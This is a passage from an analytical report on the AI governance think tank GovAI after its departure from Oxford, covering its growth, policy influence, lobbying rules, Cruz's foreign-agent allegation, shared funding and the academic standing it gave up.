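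GovAI and FHI also had different managers. Sandberg admits that FHI failed to change its informal structure properly as it grew, and Cotton-Barratt's resignation letter criticised Bostrom for delegating badly. GovAI appointed research managers and set up teams with their own leaders. GovAI might have coped with Oxford better than FHI did, especially if another department had hosted it.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, elsewhere in the university, is evidence that this was possible. Its *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* (2025) describes events in Geneva and Shanghai, and a workshop that received 80 submissions at a machine-learning conference in Vancouver. Ord now works at the initiative.

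The comparison therefore supports leaving the Faculty much more strongly than leaving Oxford. A centre whose host has stopped it from hiring can expect a large benefit from moving if it has funding and candidates waiting. GovAI's staff numbers are poor evidence that a centre would benefit from leaving a university that is merely slow, because nobody knows how fast GovAI would have grown in a department that let it recruit.

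### The costs of growing quickly

GovAI has needed a large administrative staff to keep hiring. By early 2026 it had a people operations team, two hiring specialists, a recruitment systems specialist, and a general counsel. At Oxford, university offices would have done much of this work, though slowly. GovAI expected the larger administrative team to let it hire up to 30 more people over the coming years.

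GovAI has often changed who runs its operations. Le Roux ran them at the relaunch, later moved to a partnerships role, and left in early 2023. From that summer the chief of staff managed operations on top of his other duties, until GovAI hired Ryan Fugate to lead them. Abraham Rowe succeeded Fugate in June 2025, probably less than two years after Fugate had started. GovAI does not say why Fugate left.

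GovAI's staff grew by half in 2024 while it separated from its sponsor, although it had described the year as an opportunity to consolidate after rapid growth. It expected the move to London to cause some disruption for staff.

Researchers also left quickly. Lennart Heim arrived as a fellow with little experience, became a Research Scholar and then a staff researcher, and within about two years was a leading expert on how governments can use computing hardware to regulate AI. By May 2024 he had left for RAND, an American think tank, though he remained an adjunct fellow at GovAI. GovAI calls him an advertisement for its training, which is fair, but it also lost one of its best-known specialists when he left. The new team studying how people might misuse AI changed leaders after about a year, when its leader, Luca Righetti, moved to more practical biosecurity work.

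Some turnover is intentional, because GovAI trains people for jobs elsewhere and many of its posts last only a year. The reports do not give a resignation rate for permanent staff, so it is hard to tell whether people leave GovAI unusually often.

Emma Bluemke, who had built the fellowship from the original group of four into an organised programme, left around the start of 2024. Valerie Belu took over, and the number of fellows still rose by half that year. The handover would have been much riskier under the freeze, when FHI could not count on replacing anyone.

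Supervision remains the hardest part to expand. GovAI hosted 81 fellows in three cohorts in 2025, or about 27 at a time, and its research team ended the year with 17 people, who also had their own work to do. It relies partly on outside supervisors and planned to host around 100 fellows in 2026.

In GovAI's first comprehensive survey of former fellows, in 2024, the average respondent estimated that the programme had advanced their career by a year and increased their future impact by 50%. These figures are self-reported, and fellows who benefited may have been more likely to respond. The survey also came before the number of places doubled, so it cannot show whether the larger cohorts received equally good supervision.

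## Access to policymakers and AI companies

Since leaving Oxford, GovAI has advised officials in Britain, the European Union and the United States, and has commented on AI companies' safety policies. FHI's researchers already did some of this work at Oxford, so only the additional work can be credited to the move.

### Policy work from inside Oxford

Sandberg names eight people from FHI who were invited to present to the UK Parliament, including Dafoe and Ord. Dafoe also spoke to the European Parliament's sub-committee on security and defence. Several junior researchers went on secondment to government to advise on technology policy. In 2021 FHI co-wrote a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks, and Anderljung was one of its authors. The Paymaster General, a government minister, mentioned it favourably in a speech.

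FHI also worked with companies. Between 2013 and 2016, the reinsurer Amlin gave it £0.9 million for a joint study of whether insurers' reliance on the same catastrophe models could endanger the whole industry. Sandberg thinks this was the Oxford philosophy department's first collaboration with industry. The Faculty could evidently host such work, at least before the freeze.

Officials seem to have invited these researchers because of their expertise, and their university affiliation presumably helped. The hiring freeze limited how many such researchers FHI could employ. An independent GovAI might therefore do more policy work than before, though not necessarily of a new kind.

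### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to reduce the risks those models create. The code of practice gives them detailed guidance on how to comply, as CSET explains. After an open call, the European Commission chose independent experts to lead four working groups on the code. Anderljung became a vice-chair of the fourth, which dealt with how companies manage risk internally. The groups discussed successive drafts over about nine months, and the Commission received the final version in July 2025. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 experts developed the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders.

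The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists Anderljung on its title page with eight other chairs and vice-chairs. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, later confirmed that companies could use the code to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. No other official text names a GovAI employee so prominently.

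It is much harder to tell what he changed. The chapter covers risk assessment, safety frameworks, security and incident reporting. GovAI had published research on safety frameworks, including a rubric for grading them, but leading companies were already writing such frameworks. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft with what companies were already doing or had promised to do. Any overlap it found could have come from the companies as easily as from GovAI. Members of the European Parliament also thought lobbying and geopolitics had shaped the drafting, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*.

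GovAI's other contributions to the AI Act are less well documented. GovAI wrote that its staff gave expert opinions on the Act's scope through the Commission's Joint Research Centre, but did not identify any resulting text. It also wrote that its paper on open-source models came up in the final negotiations over the Act, but did not cite a document.

One vice-chair came from an Oxford centre, so being part of the university did not rule out the role. The table uses the backgrounds given in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

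| Chair or vice-chair | Background |
|---|---|
| Matthias Samwald | Professor in Austria |
| Marta Ziosi | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |
| Alexander Zacherl | Early member of the UK AI Security Institute |
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor in Montreal |
| Daniel Privitera | Works on AI risk management in Germany |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Co-founder of the UK AI Security Institute |
| Marietje Schaake | Fellow at Stanford |
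| Markus Anderljung | GovAI |
| Anka Reuel | Doctoral student at Stanford |

At least five of the nine held university positions, counting Schaake's fellowship and Reuel's doctoral place, so the Commission evidently did not favor independent think tanks.

Anderljung might still have found the role harder to accept as an employee of the Faculty. A nine-month commitment could have exceeded his allowance for outside work and needed the division's consent. Under the freeze, FHI might also have been unable to hire anyone to cover his other duties. Ziosi worked in a different part of the university, so her appointment is weak evidence of what the Faculty would have allowed.

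### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, led by Bengio, summarises research on what advanced AI can do and what risks it may bring. It grew out of Britain's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. GovAI lists Garfinkel and its researcher Sam Manning as writers of the 2025 edition, and Manning as a contributor to an update later that year. Manning probably wrote about jobs, since GovAI had hired him to study how automation affects work. The 2024 interim edition had already cited *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper Anderljung wrote with company employees and others.

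GovAI does not say who invited the two writers or which passages they wrote. The report lists its writers, so the credit is easy to check. But they were part of a large team summarising other people's research, and the report recommends no policies. Their work may have influenced what governments believe about AI, but nobody can trace that influence to a particular decision.

Independence was probably unnecessary for this access too. Bengio is a university professor, and even Garfinkel had not entirely left academia. In November 2024 the Republican senator Ted Cruz (2024) sent the US attorney general a critical letter about GovAI, and the letter's footnotes cite Garfinkel's profile pages at Nuffield College and the Oxford Martin School, both part of Oxford.

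### American research on AI and jobs

The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan directed the Department of Labor to improve how it measures AI's effects on work. Manning responded with a paper on how the department's new AI Workforce Research Hub could do this. The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, published the paper. GovAI wrote that its researchers also discussed the subject with policymakers.

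GovAI does not claim that the department asked for the paper. Because the mandate came first, the paper could have influenced only how the department carried it out. In its report on 2025, GovAI mentions no department document that adopts Manning's proposals. The paper would be evidence of GovAI's influence, rather than just its effort, if the hub published a research plan that credited Manning or closely followed his proposals.

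An earlier case is better documented. In 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency, drafted guidance for developers on preventing the misuse of advanced AI models. GovAI researchers had answered an earlier NIST request for information, and they later commented on the draft. Cruz complained that the draft cites GovAI several times. He had a reason to exaggerate GovAI's influence, but anyone can check the citations in the public draft. They show that officials found GovAI's research useful, but not that it changed the guidance.

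GovAI could have done all of this from Oxford. Any researcher can answer a public request for comments, and an American think tank can publish a British academic. Anton Korinek, GovAI's economist on the Senate's AI forum in 2023, was a professor. But an Oxford faculty would have found it harder to keep staff in Washington who could follow up such a paper with regular meetings.

### Private advice

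GovAI publishes research and also offers tailored analysis to governments and companies. In 2023 it wrote several memos for British officials. By 2025 it was receiving a growing number of requests from public bodies and from AI companies drafting safety policies. It doesn't publish the memos or a list of the requests.

GovAI's advice to companies concerns their safety frameworks, in which a developer sets out what level of risk it would consider unacceptable and how it will stay below that level. GovAI gave feedback to some of the companies that had promised frameworks at the Seoul summit, but has not named them or said what they changed. In 2026 it planned to study how companies could comply with new legal requirements in California, New York and the EU.

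Private feedback has some advantages over a published critique because a company can share an unfinished draft, and a researcher can point out a weakness before the company commits itself publicly. But outsiders cannot judge whether GovAI's advice made a framework stricter or only made it look more credible. GovAI's conflict-of-interest policy restricts donations from companies but does not require GovAI to disclose whom it advises. A yearly list of the companies it advises would help, even if the advice stayed private.

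There is more outside evidence for GovAI's work with the British government. Cruz cites a page by the UK AI Security Institute on its research collaborations with GovAI. The two organisations have published papers together on safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough for a particular use. They also co-hosted the November 2024 conference on safety frameworks in San Francisco.

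Working with governments and companies was possible at Oxford. FHI had prepared tailored analysis for officials from several governments during the pandemic, and it had worked closely with a company on the Amlin project. Informal advice would have been easier, but central administration had to sign any formal agreement, which would have been awkward if a company wanted comments on a draft within a week.

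### Secondments and former fellows

GovAI continued to lend researchers to governments after leaving Oxford, and apparently expanded the practice. Staff went to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology from 2023, and some also worked at the AI Security Institute in 2024. Two more supported the OECD's forecasting unit. GovAI wrote that secondments rose again in 2025, but it gave no totals, so the increase over the Oxford years is impossible to measure.

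A secondment probably gives a researcher more influence than a memo does, because the researcher is present when colleagues change a draft. However, GovAI loses the researcher for months and usually cannot publish what they worked on.

GovAI also gains access to government through its former fellows, though this takes longer. They have worked in the US Senate, the Departments of War, Commerce and Homeland Security, the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office. Others went to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, or to think tanks ranging from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the Tony Blair Institute. About 60% of alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. The rest are mostly studying, in temporary jobs or working in other fields.

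GovAI cannot take credit for all these careers, because the fellowship is very selective and people who win a place might have found similar jobs anyway. A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place would give a better estimate of the fellowship's effect, but GovAI has not published one. Former fellows do not represent GovAI in their later jobs, though they know its research and may answer its emails more readily than a stranger's.

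Jade Leung, one of the most senior former members in government, joined during the Oxford years. She was on the governance team when it started at FHI in 2017 and later worked at OpenAI. By November 2025 she was the prime minister's AI adviser and chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute. Her career suggests that the group could already produce influential officials when it was at Oxford. The nonprofit has trained far more people, but most of them finished their fellowships only recently, and few have had time to reach such a post.

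### London and Washington

GovAI moved to London in 2025 partly to be closer to policymakers. In September that year, GovAI and the British Foreign Policy Group brought together 10 to 15 experts to discuss Britain's AI partnerships and whether the country could mediate between the United States and China. On 10 November, GovAI held an event in London to mark two years since the Bletchley summit. Speakers included AI minister Kanishka Narayan, Leung, and a researcher from Google DeepMind.

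Meetings with officials are easier to arrange in London, where an official can attend one and be back at work the same afternoon. But Oxford is only about an hour away by train, and FHI's researchers had spoken in Parliament while based there. The London office probably helps GovAI more by allowing frequent, informal contact than by giving it access to people who would otherwise have refused to meet it.

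In spring 2024, GovAI hoped to hire one or two policy researchers in Washington. It spent comparatively little time on American policymakers that year and described NIST as its main point of contact. In 2025, it recruited two Research Scholars to work on US policy and ran its first fellowship in Washington. It now has an office there and some staff in San Francisco.

GovAI's American research also changed. In 2023 its advice to US agencies was largely about export controls, accountability and national priorities for AI. By 2025 it was also writing about export promotion, the cost of American data centres and how the government could carry out its AI Action Plan. These subjects suited an administration that wanted to build AI quickly. GovAI may have been adapting to its audience, or it may have thought these subjects had become more important. A think tank that wants officials to read its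 work has to adapt to them somewhat, but it can end up studying only what the current government already wants to know.

Independence seems to have helped GovAI most in Washington. Its parent organisation is now American, so it can rent offices and employ people there without asking a British university. Oxford could have approved a Washington branch, but it is hard to imagine the Faculty doing so while it was stopping FHI from hiring in Oxford.

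### What American charity law permits

A 501(c)(3) may lobby within limits, but it may not support or oppose candidates for public office. By default, lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of its activities, and the law does not define this as a percentage. Most such charities can instead choose a spending limit under section 501(h) of the tax code. The limit is 20% of the first $500,000 that a charity spends on its purposes in a year, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a maximum of $1 million. The charity may spend no more than a quarter of its limit on urging the public to lobby.

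GovAI doesn't state in its annual reports which rule it uses. If it chose the spending limit and all of its $11.9 million in 2025 expenses counted, it could have spent about $745,000 on lobbying, enough to pay for several full-time lobbyists. Up to about $186,000 of that could have gone to appeals to the public.

GovAI probably uses little of this allowance, because the tax rules define lobbying narrowly, as attempts to influence legislation. GovAI's comments to the Commerce Department on export controls would therefore not count, and neither would technical advice that a congressional committee had requested in writing. A research paper can favour a bill without counting as lobbying if it sets out the facts fully and fairly and does not urge readers to contact their representatives. But a GovAI researcher who asked a senator's aide to support the same bill would normally be lobbying.

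Oxford is also a charity, and English law limits its political activity. GovAI therefore exchanged one set of restrictions for another when it left, although its own lawyers can now decide what is acceptable.

### Foreign influence and shared funders

Cruz's letter is the most prominent public attack on GovAI's policy work. FedScoop reported that he sent it on 21 November 2024 and released it in early December. He argued that GovAI should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which requires people to disclose political work they do in the United States for a foreign government or organisation. As examples of such work, he cited GovAI's comments to federal agencies, its appearance at the Senate forum, the San Francisco conference and lobbying by its staff in Washington.

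As evidence of lobbying, Cruz cites GovAI's report on 2023, in which GovAI wrote only that Garfinkel and Anderljung had met policymakers. These meetings may not have been lobbying under the tax rules, but FARA's definition of political activity is much broader and includes attempts to influence a federal agency. A comment to NIST could therefore be unrestricted under the tax rules but still require GovAI to register under FARA if it made the comment on behalf of a foreign government.

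Cruz's argument is weakest on whether GovAI was acting for anyone else. He shows that its leaders lived in Britain and that it worked with the UK AI Security Institute. He offers no evidence that the British government directed or paid for its comments to American agencies, and GovAI's largest known funder was American. His best example is the conference, which a British government body co-hosted, but this does not by itself prove that the government controlled GovAI.

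Cruz also called GovAI's American branch a shell subsidiary with a virtual office. GovAI says the American organisation is the parent. Cruz was right that GovAI had little presence in the United States at the time, though it now has a Washington office. His letter made an allegation and asked the Justice Department for records, but it was not an official finding that GovAI broke the law.

An Oxford centre might also have faced this criticism. FARA exempts academic work, but Cruz argues that the exemption protects only people who do nothing political. If he is right, a university researcher who lobbied for a foreign government would lose it too. However, Oxford's name might have made the accusation sound less plausible, and GovAI's separate chapters on "policy engagement" gave hostile readers plenty to quote.

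A more general criticism is that a few philanthropists have gained too much influence over AI policy by funding many of the experts whom governments consult. The EU code gives some grounds for this concern. Open Philanthropy funded both GovAI and the Oxford initiative where Ziosi worked, so at least two of the nine people who led the safety chapter came from groups it supported. Anderljung had also written papers with Reuel and Rajkumar. Officials may sometimes have mistaken the views of people who had worked together for years for several independent opinions.

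The Commission could reply that it held an open call, appointed experts from many institutions and consulted more than 1,000 stakeholders. Companies had far more money than any think tank to spend on arguing against rules they disliked. GovAI also states that the formal policy advice it lists reflects the views of its researchers rather than the organisation. That is a reasonable protection for academic freedom, but it does little about shared funding, because a funder can influence policy by choosing which researchers to support.

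GovAI says the demand exists because governments lack staff and expertise. This is probably true, and it is also why the criticism deserves attention. Open Philanthropy funded AI governance research when few other funders were interested, so when ministers suddenly needed specialists in 2023, many of those available had received its support. Governments could widen their choice of advisers by funding more of this research themselves, and could ask outside advisers to name their main funders. GovAI would probably have had much the same funders if it had stayed at Oxford.

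## The academic standing GovAI gave up and what it kept

After leaving Oxford, GovAI could pay for new offices and administrators, but it could not award doctorates or call its staff Oxford academics. How much it lost depends on what its researchers had at FHI, where most people worked on short contracts and few had the job security that outsiders associate with a university post.

### The parts of academic standing

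GovAI's published record covers only some of these losses. The rest have to be inferred from how universities and public funders generally work.

| Part | What happened | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford's name | Lost, apart from some addresses | Documented |
| Professorships | Lost, though some members hold them elsewhere | Documented |
| Job security | Most researchers had little to lose | Partly inferred |
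| Doctoral supervision | Lost, and partly replaced by fellowships | Inferred |
| Public research grants | Harder to obtain | Inferred |
| Visas | Replaced at GovAI's expense | Documented |
| Libraries | Probably lost, except through university colleagues | Inferred |
| Ethics review | Probably replaced through university partners | Inferred |
| Academic freedom | Legal protection lost, weaker custom in its place | Partly inferred |

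Oxford's name probably helped most in the early years. Sandberg recalls that people once sneered at many of FHI's subjects, and he quotes a colleague who thought FHI had given such work legitimacy. By 2023 ministers were looking for people who understood advanced AI, so GovAI needed less help to be taken seriously.

The Oxford name still appears in places. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) lists the affiliation "Centre for the Governance of AI, Oxford, UK". The article came out in August 2025, four months after the office had moved to London, but was probably submitted before the move. "Oxford" here means the city, though a reader could easily take it for the university.

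Dafoe gave up the most job security, because he had been an associate professor. FHI's other researchers already had little. GovAI now offers some people more permanent jobs, but its team page lists only eight research fellows, compared with 15 scholars, whose posts normally last a year. The move seems to have left young researchers with a different kind of temporary job.

The loss of doctoral students was more serious. FHI's scholarship scheme had brought in Oxford students of law, engineering, computer science, medicine and zoology, who spent years near its researchers. Only a university can admit doctoral students and appoint their supervisors, so GovAI researchers can now advise them only informally or, if the university agrees, as outside co-supervisors. GovAI's fellowships reach many more people, but they last three months, which is too short to write a thesis.

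Public grants mattered less. The European Research Council gave FHI €2 million for a project on decisions under deep uncertainty, so researchers in GovAI's old building could win such grants. British public funders normally restrict their grants to universities and to research organisations they have approved. GovAI could seek approval or join a university-led bid, but it has not reported doing either. FHI's experience also suggests that relying on such money can divert researchers from their main work. Sandberg writes that in FHI's early years, its researchers sometimes had to work on less relevant subjects to pay the bills.

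Visas and libraries are mainly practical problems. GovAI counts visas among its staff costs. A small charity cannot match Oxford's journal subscriptions, though many papers on AI are free online.

Ethics review is harder to replace, because GovAI still studies people. In 2025 GovAI listed a survey of American local officials, a survey of experts on risk thresholds and a randomised trial of AI tools in legal work. Universities require an ethics committee to approve such research, and journals often ask for proof. Baobao Zhang, who co-wrote the survey of officials, is a professor at Syracuse University, so a university committee may well have reviewed the survey. GovAI has not described what it does when a study has no university partner.

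English universities, unlike ordinary charities, also have a legal duty to protect academics who express unpopular opinions. Following a looser custom at GovAI, Chan's *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* includes the standard notice that research blog posts represent their authors' views and not the organisation's. The notice allows colleagues to disagree in public and shields GovAI from blame, but it does not protect the job of a researcher whose conclusions upset a donor. FHI's researchers had the legal protection, though it was of limited use to people whose contracts could expire.

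### Two accounts of GovAI's origin

GovAI wrote on an older version of its website that Dafoe had founded it in 2018, when he was an associate professor at Oxford. It treated the earlier groups at Yale and Oxford as predecessors. It now dates its beginning to the Yale group of 2016, and at the start of 2026 Garfinkel wrote that GovAI was ten years old.

Both accounts are based on the same events, but they differ on whether GovAI began when its people started working on AI governance or when it received the title of "centre" at Oxford.

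The older version introduced GovAI through an Oxford academic, which was useful for a new organisation that had just left its university. The current version starts GovAI's history two years earlier and presents Oxford as one of several hosts. GovAI hasn't explained the change. It may simply have considered the research group's first year the natural starting point, although as an American charity it also has some reason to mention Yale.

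GovAI has also been inconsistent about who founded it. The older account credits Dafoe alone, while its team page says Jade Leung helped co-found and lead it. For a funder who wants to know how long GovAI has managed its own affairs, the dates that matter are 2021, when it left the university, and 2024, when it acquired its own legal entities.

### Publications in 2021 and 2025

Peer review, in which other specialists assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it, is the closest thing to a measure of academic output. In its report on 2021, GovAI said where each item was published, but it did not do so in its report for 2025, so the second column below is incomplete.

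| Type | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed journal | 7 (29%) | At least 2 (7%) |
| Peer-reviewed conference | 4 (17%) | At least 1 (4%) |
| Preprint or working paper | 6 (25%) | 4 (14%) |
| GovAI's own report | 3 (13%) | 4 (14%) |
| Another body's report | 3 (13%) | 2 (7%) |
| Commentary | 1 (4%) | None in the main list |
| Not established | None | 15 (54%) |
| Total | 24 | 28 |

The count includes each item in GovAI's main list once, classified by where it appeared. An essay in a peer-reviewed journal therefore counts as a journal article, which may slightly inflate the 2021 figures. The exception is a piece in *Nature* that GovAI calls a comment. The table leaves out seven publications by affiliates in 2021, as well as talks, newspaper articles and forum posts. For 2025 it leaves out eight shorter pieces, mostly policy analysis and magazine articles, which GovAI listed separately.

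For 2025, "preprint" means that GovAI linked to a preprint, which authors post online without waiting for peer review. "Own report" covers four items that GovAI describes as reports.

The three confirmed papers from 2025 are the article by Williams and colleagues in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation* and two papers on AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks such as shopping online for a user. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, proposed shared protocols for purposes such as tracing an agent's actions to a responsible person. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), in the proceedings of a conference on AI ethics, set out what information investigators need when an agent causes harm.

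The peer-reviewed share appears to have fallen from 46% in 2021 to 11%, but this is uncertain because 11% is only a minimum. To match the 2021 share, 13 of the 28 publications would have to be peer-reviewed, including ten of the 19 preprints and unclassified items. That is possible, since some were probably under review when GovAI compiled the list or had already appeared at conferences.

Even a confirmed fall would be hard to attribute to leaving Oxford. Only four of the 24 items from 2021 are dated after October, when GovAI relaunched, so that year's list mostly records work done inside the university. AI researchers have also come to rely on preprints, wherever they work. The lists also include papers to which GovAI contributed very little, and one 2025 preprint has 44 authors.

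Staff changes explain more of the shift away from journal articles. Dafoe or Ding wrote or co-wrote five of the seven journal articles in 2021. Both were political scientists who wrote for journals such as *Security Studies* and the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. Dafoe now works for Google DeepMind, and Ding is an assistant professor at George Washington University, where journal articles matter for promotion. The researchers who followed them at GovAI write more about company safety policies, biological threats and jobs, for readers who seldom read political science journals.

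The total also rose by only four publications, although GovAI had roughly four times as many people by the end of 2025. Many of the new staff ran fellowships or operations, and a publication count gives a short essay the same weight as a two-year study. Still, GovAI called 2025 its most productive research year yet, and a funder could reasonably ask how it measured that.

### Academic colleagues after the move

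GovAI kept much of its access to universities through the people it works with. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* lists university affiliations for six of its eight authors, at Harvard, Oxford, Cambridge, Johns Hopkins and the Australian National University. One of the six, Gillian Hadfield, had written the *Nature* comment with Dafoe in 2021, so at least one such partnership outlasted both his directorship and the link with Oxford. Another, Kevin Wei, was at Harvard Law School at the time and is now a GovAI research scholar.

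In 2021 GovAI's list included work by Anton Korinek with Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate in economics. GovAI's website still mentions its researchers' publications in *International Organization*, *Science* and NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Their work had appeared in all three by the end of 2021, so these publications are better evidence of what GovAI achieved at Oxford than of what it has done since.

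GovAI's affiliates are a weaker link to universities than one might expect from a group of 26. Only Zhang and Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon are professors at ordinary universities. Lennart Heim teaches at RAND's graduate school, and Lewis Hammond is a doctoral candidate at Oxford. Google DeepMind employs four affiliates, and most of the others work at think tanks, charities or companies.

A university affiliation can be shared in this way because co-authors bring their own libraries, ethics committees and reputations, but GovAI doesn't control any of these. If Chan's co-authors stopped collaborating, GovAI would have to find others, while an Oxford department would keep its university affiliation.

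### The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative

AI governance research continued at Oxford after GovAI left. FHI kept a small team until it closed. The Faculty evidently had no objection to the subject, since it opened its own Institute for Ethics in AI in 2021 with a donation from the financier Stephen Schwarzman. According to the institute's *About the Institute*, its work includes safety and governance but is "anchored in philosophy and humane learning".

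The closest successor to GovAI at Oxford is the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which belongs to a different part of the university. The Oxford Martin School announced it on 4 September 2023 in *New programmes to focus on challenges of Net Zero, AI and critical* (2023), together with programmes on climate policy and critical metals. Oxford was starting the initiative while FHI, another AI governance group, was in its last months.

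The initiative has some continuity with FHI. The same school was FHI's first funder and, by Sandberg's account, supplied 60% of its money up to 2016. Sandberg also lists Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning who now helps lead the initiative, among the people who spoke to Parliament for FHI.

The other leader is Robert Trager, a political scientist. He was on GovAI's team in 2021 while a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles. That year he and Dafoe wrote a paper on when an advantage for attackers can improve welfare. He later moved to Oxford. According to Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Robert Trager*, he is also GovAI's International Governance Lead and a senior research fellow at Oxford's school of government. He holds the kind of dual appointment that Oxford refused Dafoe, although his outside organisation is a charity rather than an AI company.

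The initiative's launch announcement does not include a budget. The initiative's largest known grant came in March 2025, when Open Philanthropy recommended £4,251,555 over four years for a programme in technical AI governance. The money supports postgraduates, postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty, according to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative*.

With this money the initiative can support doctoral students at Oxford, which GovAI can't do. In its *AIGI Spring Newsletter* (2025), the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said it planned to support four to eight a year with the university's Department of Engineering Science. The students would have backgrounds in engineering or computer science and would also study the social and legal effects of AI. Oxford had lost FHI's scholarship scheme less than a year before the programme began.

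The two organisations share people and work. Besides Ord and Dafoe, the initiative has taken on Joslyn Barnhart, a GovAI affiliate employed by Google DeepMind, as a visiting fellow. According to Oxford Talks, Ben Bucknall, then a GovAI research scholar, spoke in October 2024 at an event the initiative organised for researchers. Trager and GovAI staff wrote the 2025 survey on risk thresholds together, and both organisations include it in their publication lists.

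GovAI and the initiative are still separate, with the initiative answering to the university and GovAI to its own board. Nothing suggests that GovAI planned the initiative as a way back into Oxford, and Trager's two posts could have resulted from an ordinary academic move. But they give GovAI a senior colleague at Oxford without giving Oxford a say in GovAI's hiring. This link depends heavily on one person, as GovAI's original place in the university did.

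The initiative also suggests that a group may not have to choose between academic standing and practical work. Its researchers have given evidence to MPs, and the Oxford Martin School's *Governing AI for the public good* (2026) presents "academic credibility" as part of what the school offers policymakers. GovAI might have had both if it had belonged to this part of Oxford in 2021, but the initiative did not exist then.

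### Do peer review and tenure improve the work?

Supporters of peer review argue that a paper is more trustworthy when specialists with no stake in it have checked it for mistakes. This matters for GovAI because officials and companies may act on its estimates. In a 2025 report, Luca Righetti estimated that if AI enabled many more science graduates to make dangerous pathogens and plan attacks with them, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. He equated that increase with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. A government could use such an estimate to set a safety threshold.

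GovAI published the report itself, but had it reviewed by six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. They reached similar median estimates, though all of them were highly uncertain. For a forecast, this may be a tougher test than review by two or three journal referees. The main difference is that a journal editor can reject a paper, whereas GovAI decided for itself whether to publish and presumably had some say in who reviewed the report.

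The slowness of peer review, which critics raise in reply, is less of a problem in AI research than it used to be. GovAI posted *Infrastructure for AI Agents* in January 2025, and the journal published it in May. Ezell and colleagues posted their preprint in August, about two months before the conference proceedings came out. Both papers may have been submitted before they were posted, so these gaps may not cover the whole review. But review delayed the official versions more than it delayed the ideas, because anyone could read the preprints in the meantime.

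Speed is a better argument for reports on short-lived policy questions. Amelia Michael's comparison of data-centre costs in America and the United Arab Emirates addressed a decision that companies were already making. She called her estimates provisional because nobody had yet built a data centre in the Emirates as large as the one she modelled. A journal might have asked her to wait for better data, and the investments would have been under way by the time she had it.

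A second criticism is that academic life rewards safe topics. Sandberg's account partly supports this. He writes that FHI's early researchers felt strong pressure to produce papers other academics would recognise, and the Faculty later cared more about prestigious journals than FHI did. Yet peer-reviewed journals published some of FHI's strangest work, including Bostrom's argument in *Global Policy* that some future technology might destroy civilisation by default, and an estimate in *Scientific Reports* of the natural rate of human extinction.

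Referees therefore seem to have been less of an obstacle than grant committees and appointment panels. Open Philanthropy's general support had already freed FHI from chasing conventional grants at Oxford. GovAI had to leave the university to escape the Faculty's hiring process, but not to escape the pressure to win grants.

In principle, a tenured professor can criticise a donor, a minister or her own university without risking her salary. A GovAI researcher depends on an employer that depends largely on one funder. But this argument for tenure was weaker at FHI, because hardly anyone on GovAI's Oxford team had tenure to give up. For most of them, the relevant comparison is between a fixed-term university contract and a job at a charity, either of which can end when the money or the goodwill runs out.

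The professors on GovAI's board and among its co-authors are a partial substitute, since they can object to a decision without endangering their main income. But they can only object to what they see, and none of them is responsible for checking every report before GovAI publishes it.

If the loss of academic standing were damaging GovAI's work, the first signs would probably be university researchers declining to write with it, journals rejecting papers they would once have accepted, or outside experts finding serious errors in reports officials had already used. The co-authors on GovAI's 2025 papers suggest that university researchers are still willing to write with it. Outsiders could more easily judge whether journals are rejecting such papers if GovAI's annual report again listed where each paper was published, as it did in 2021.
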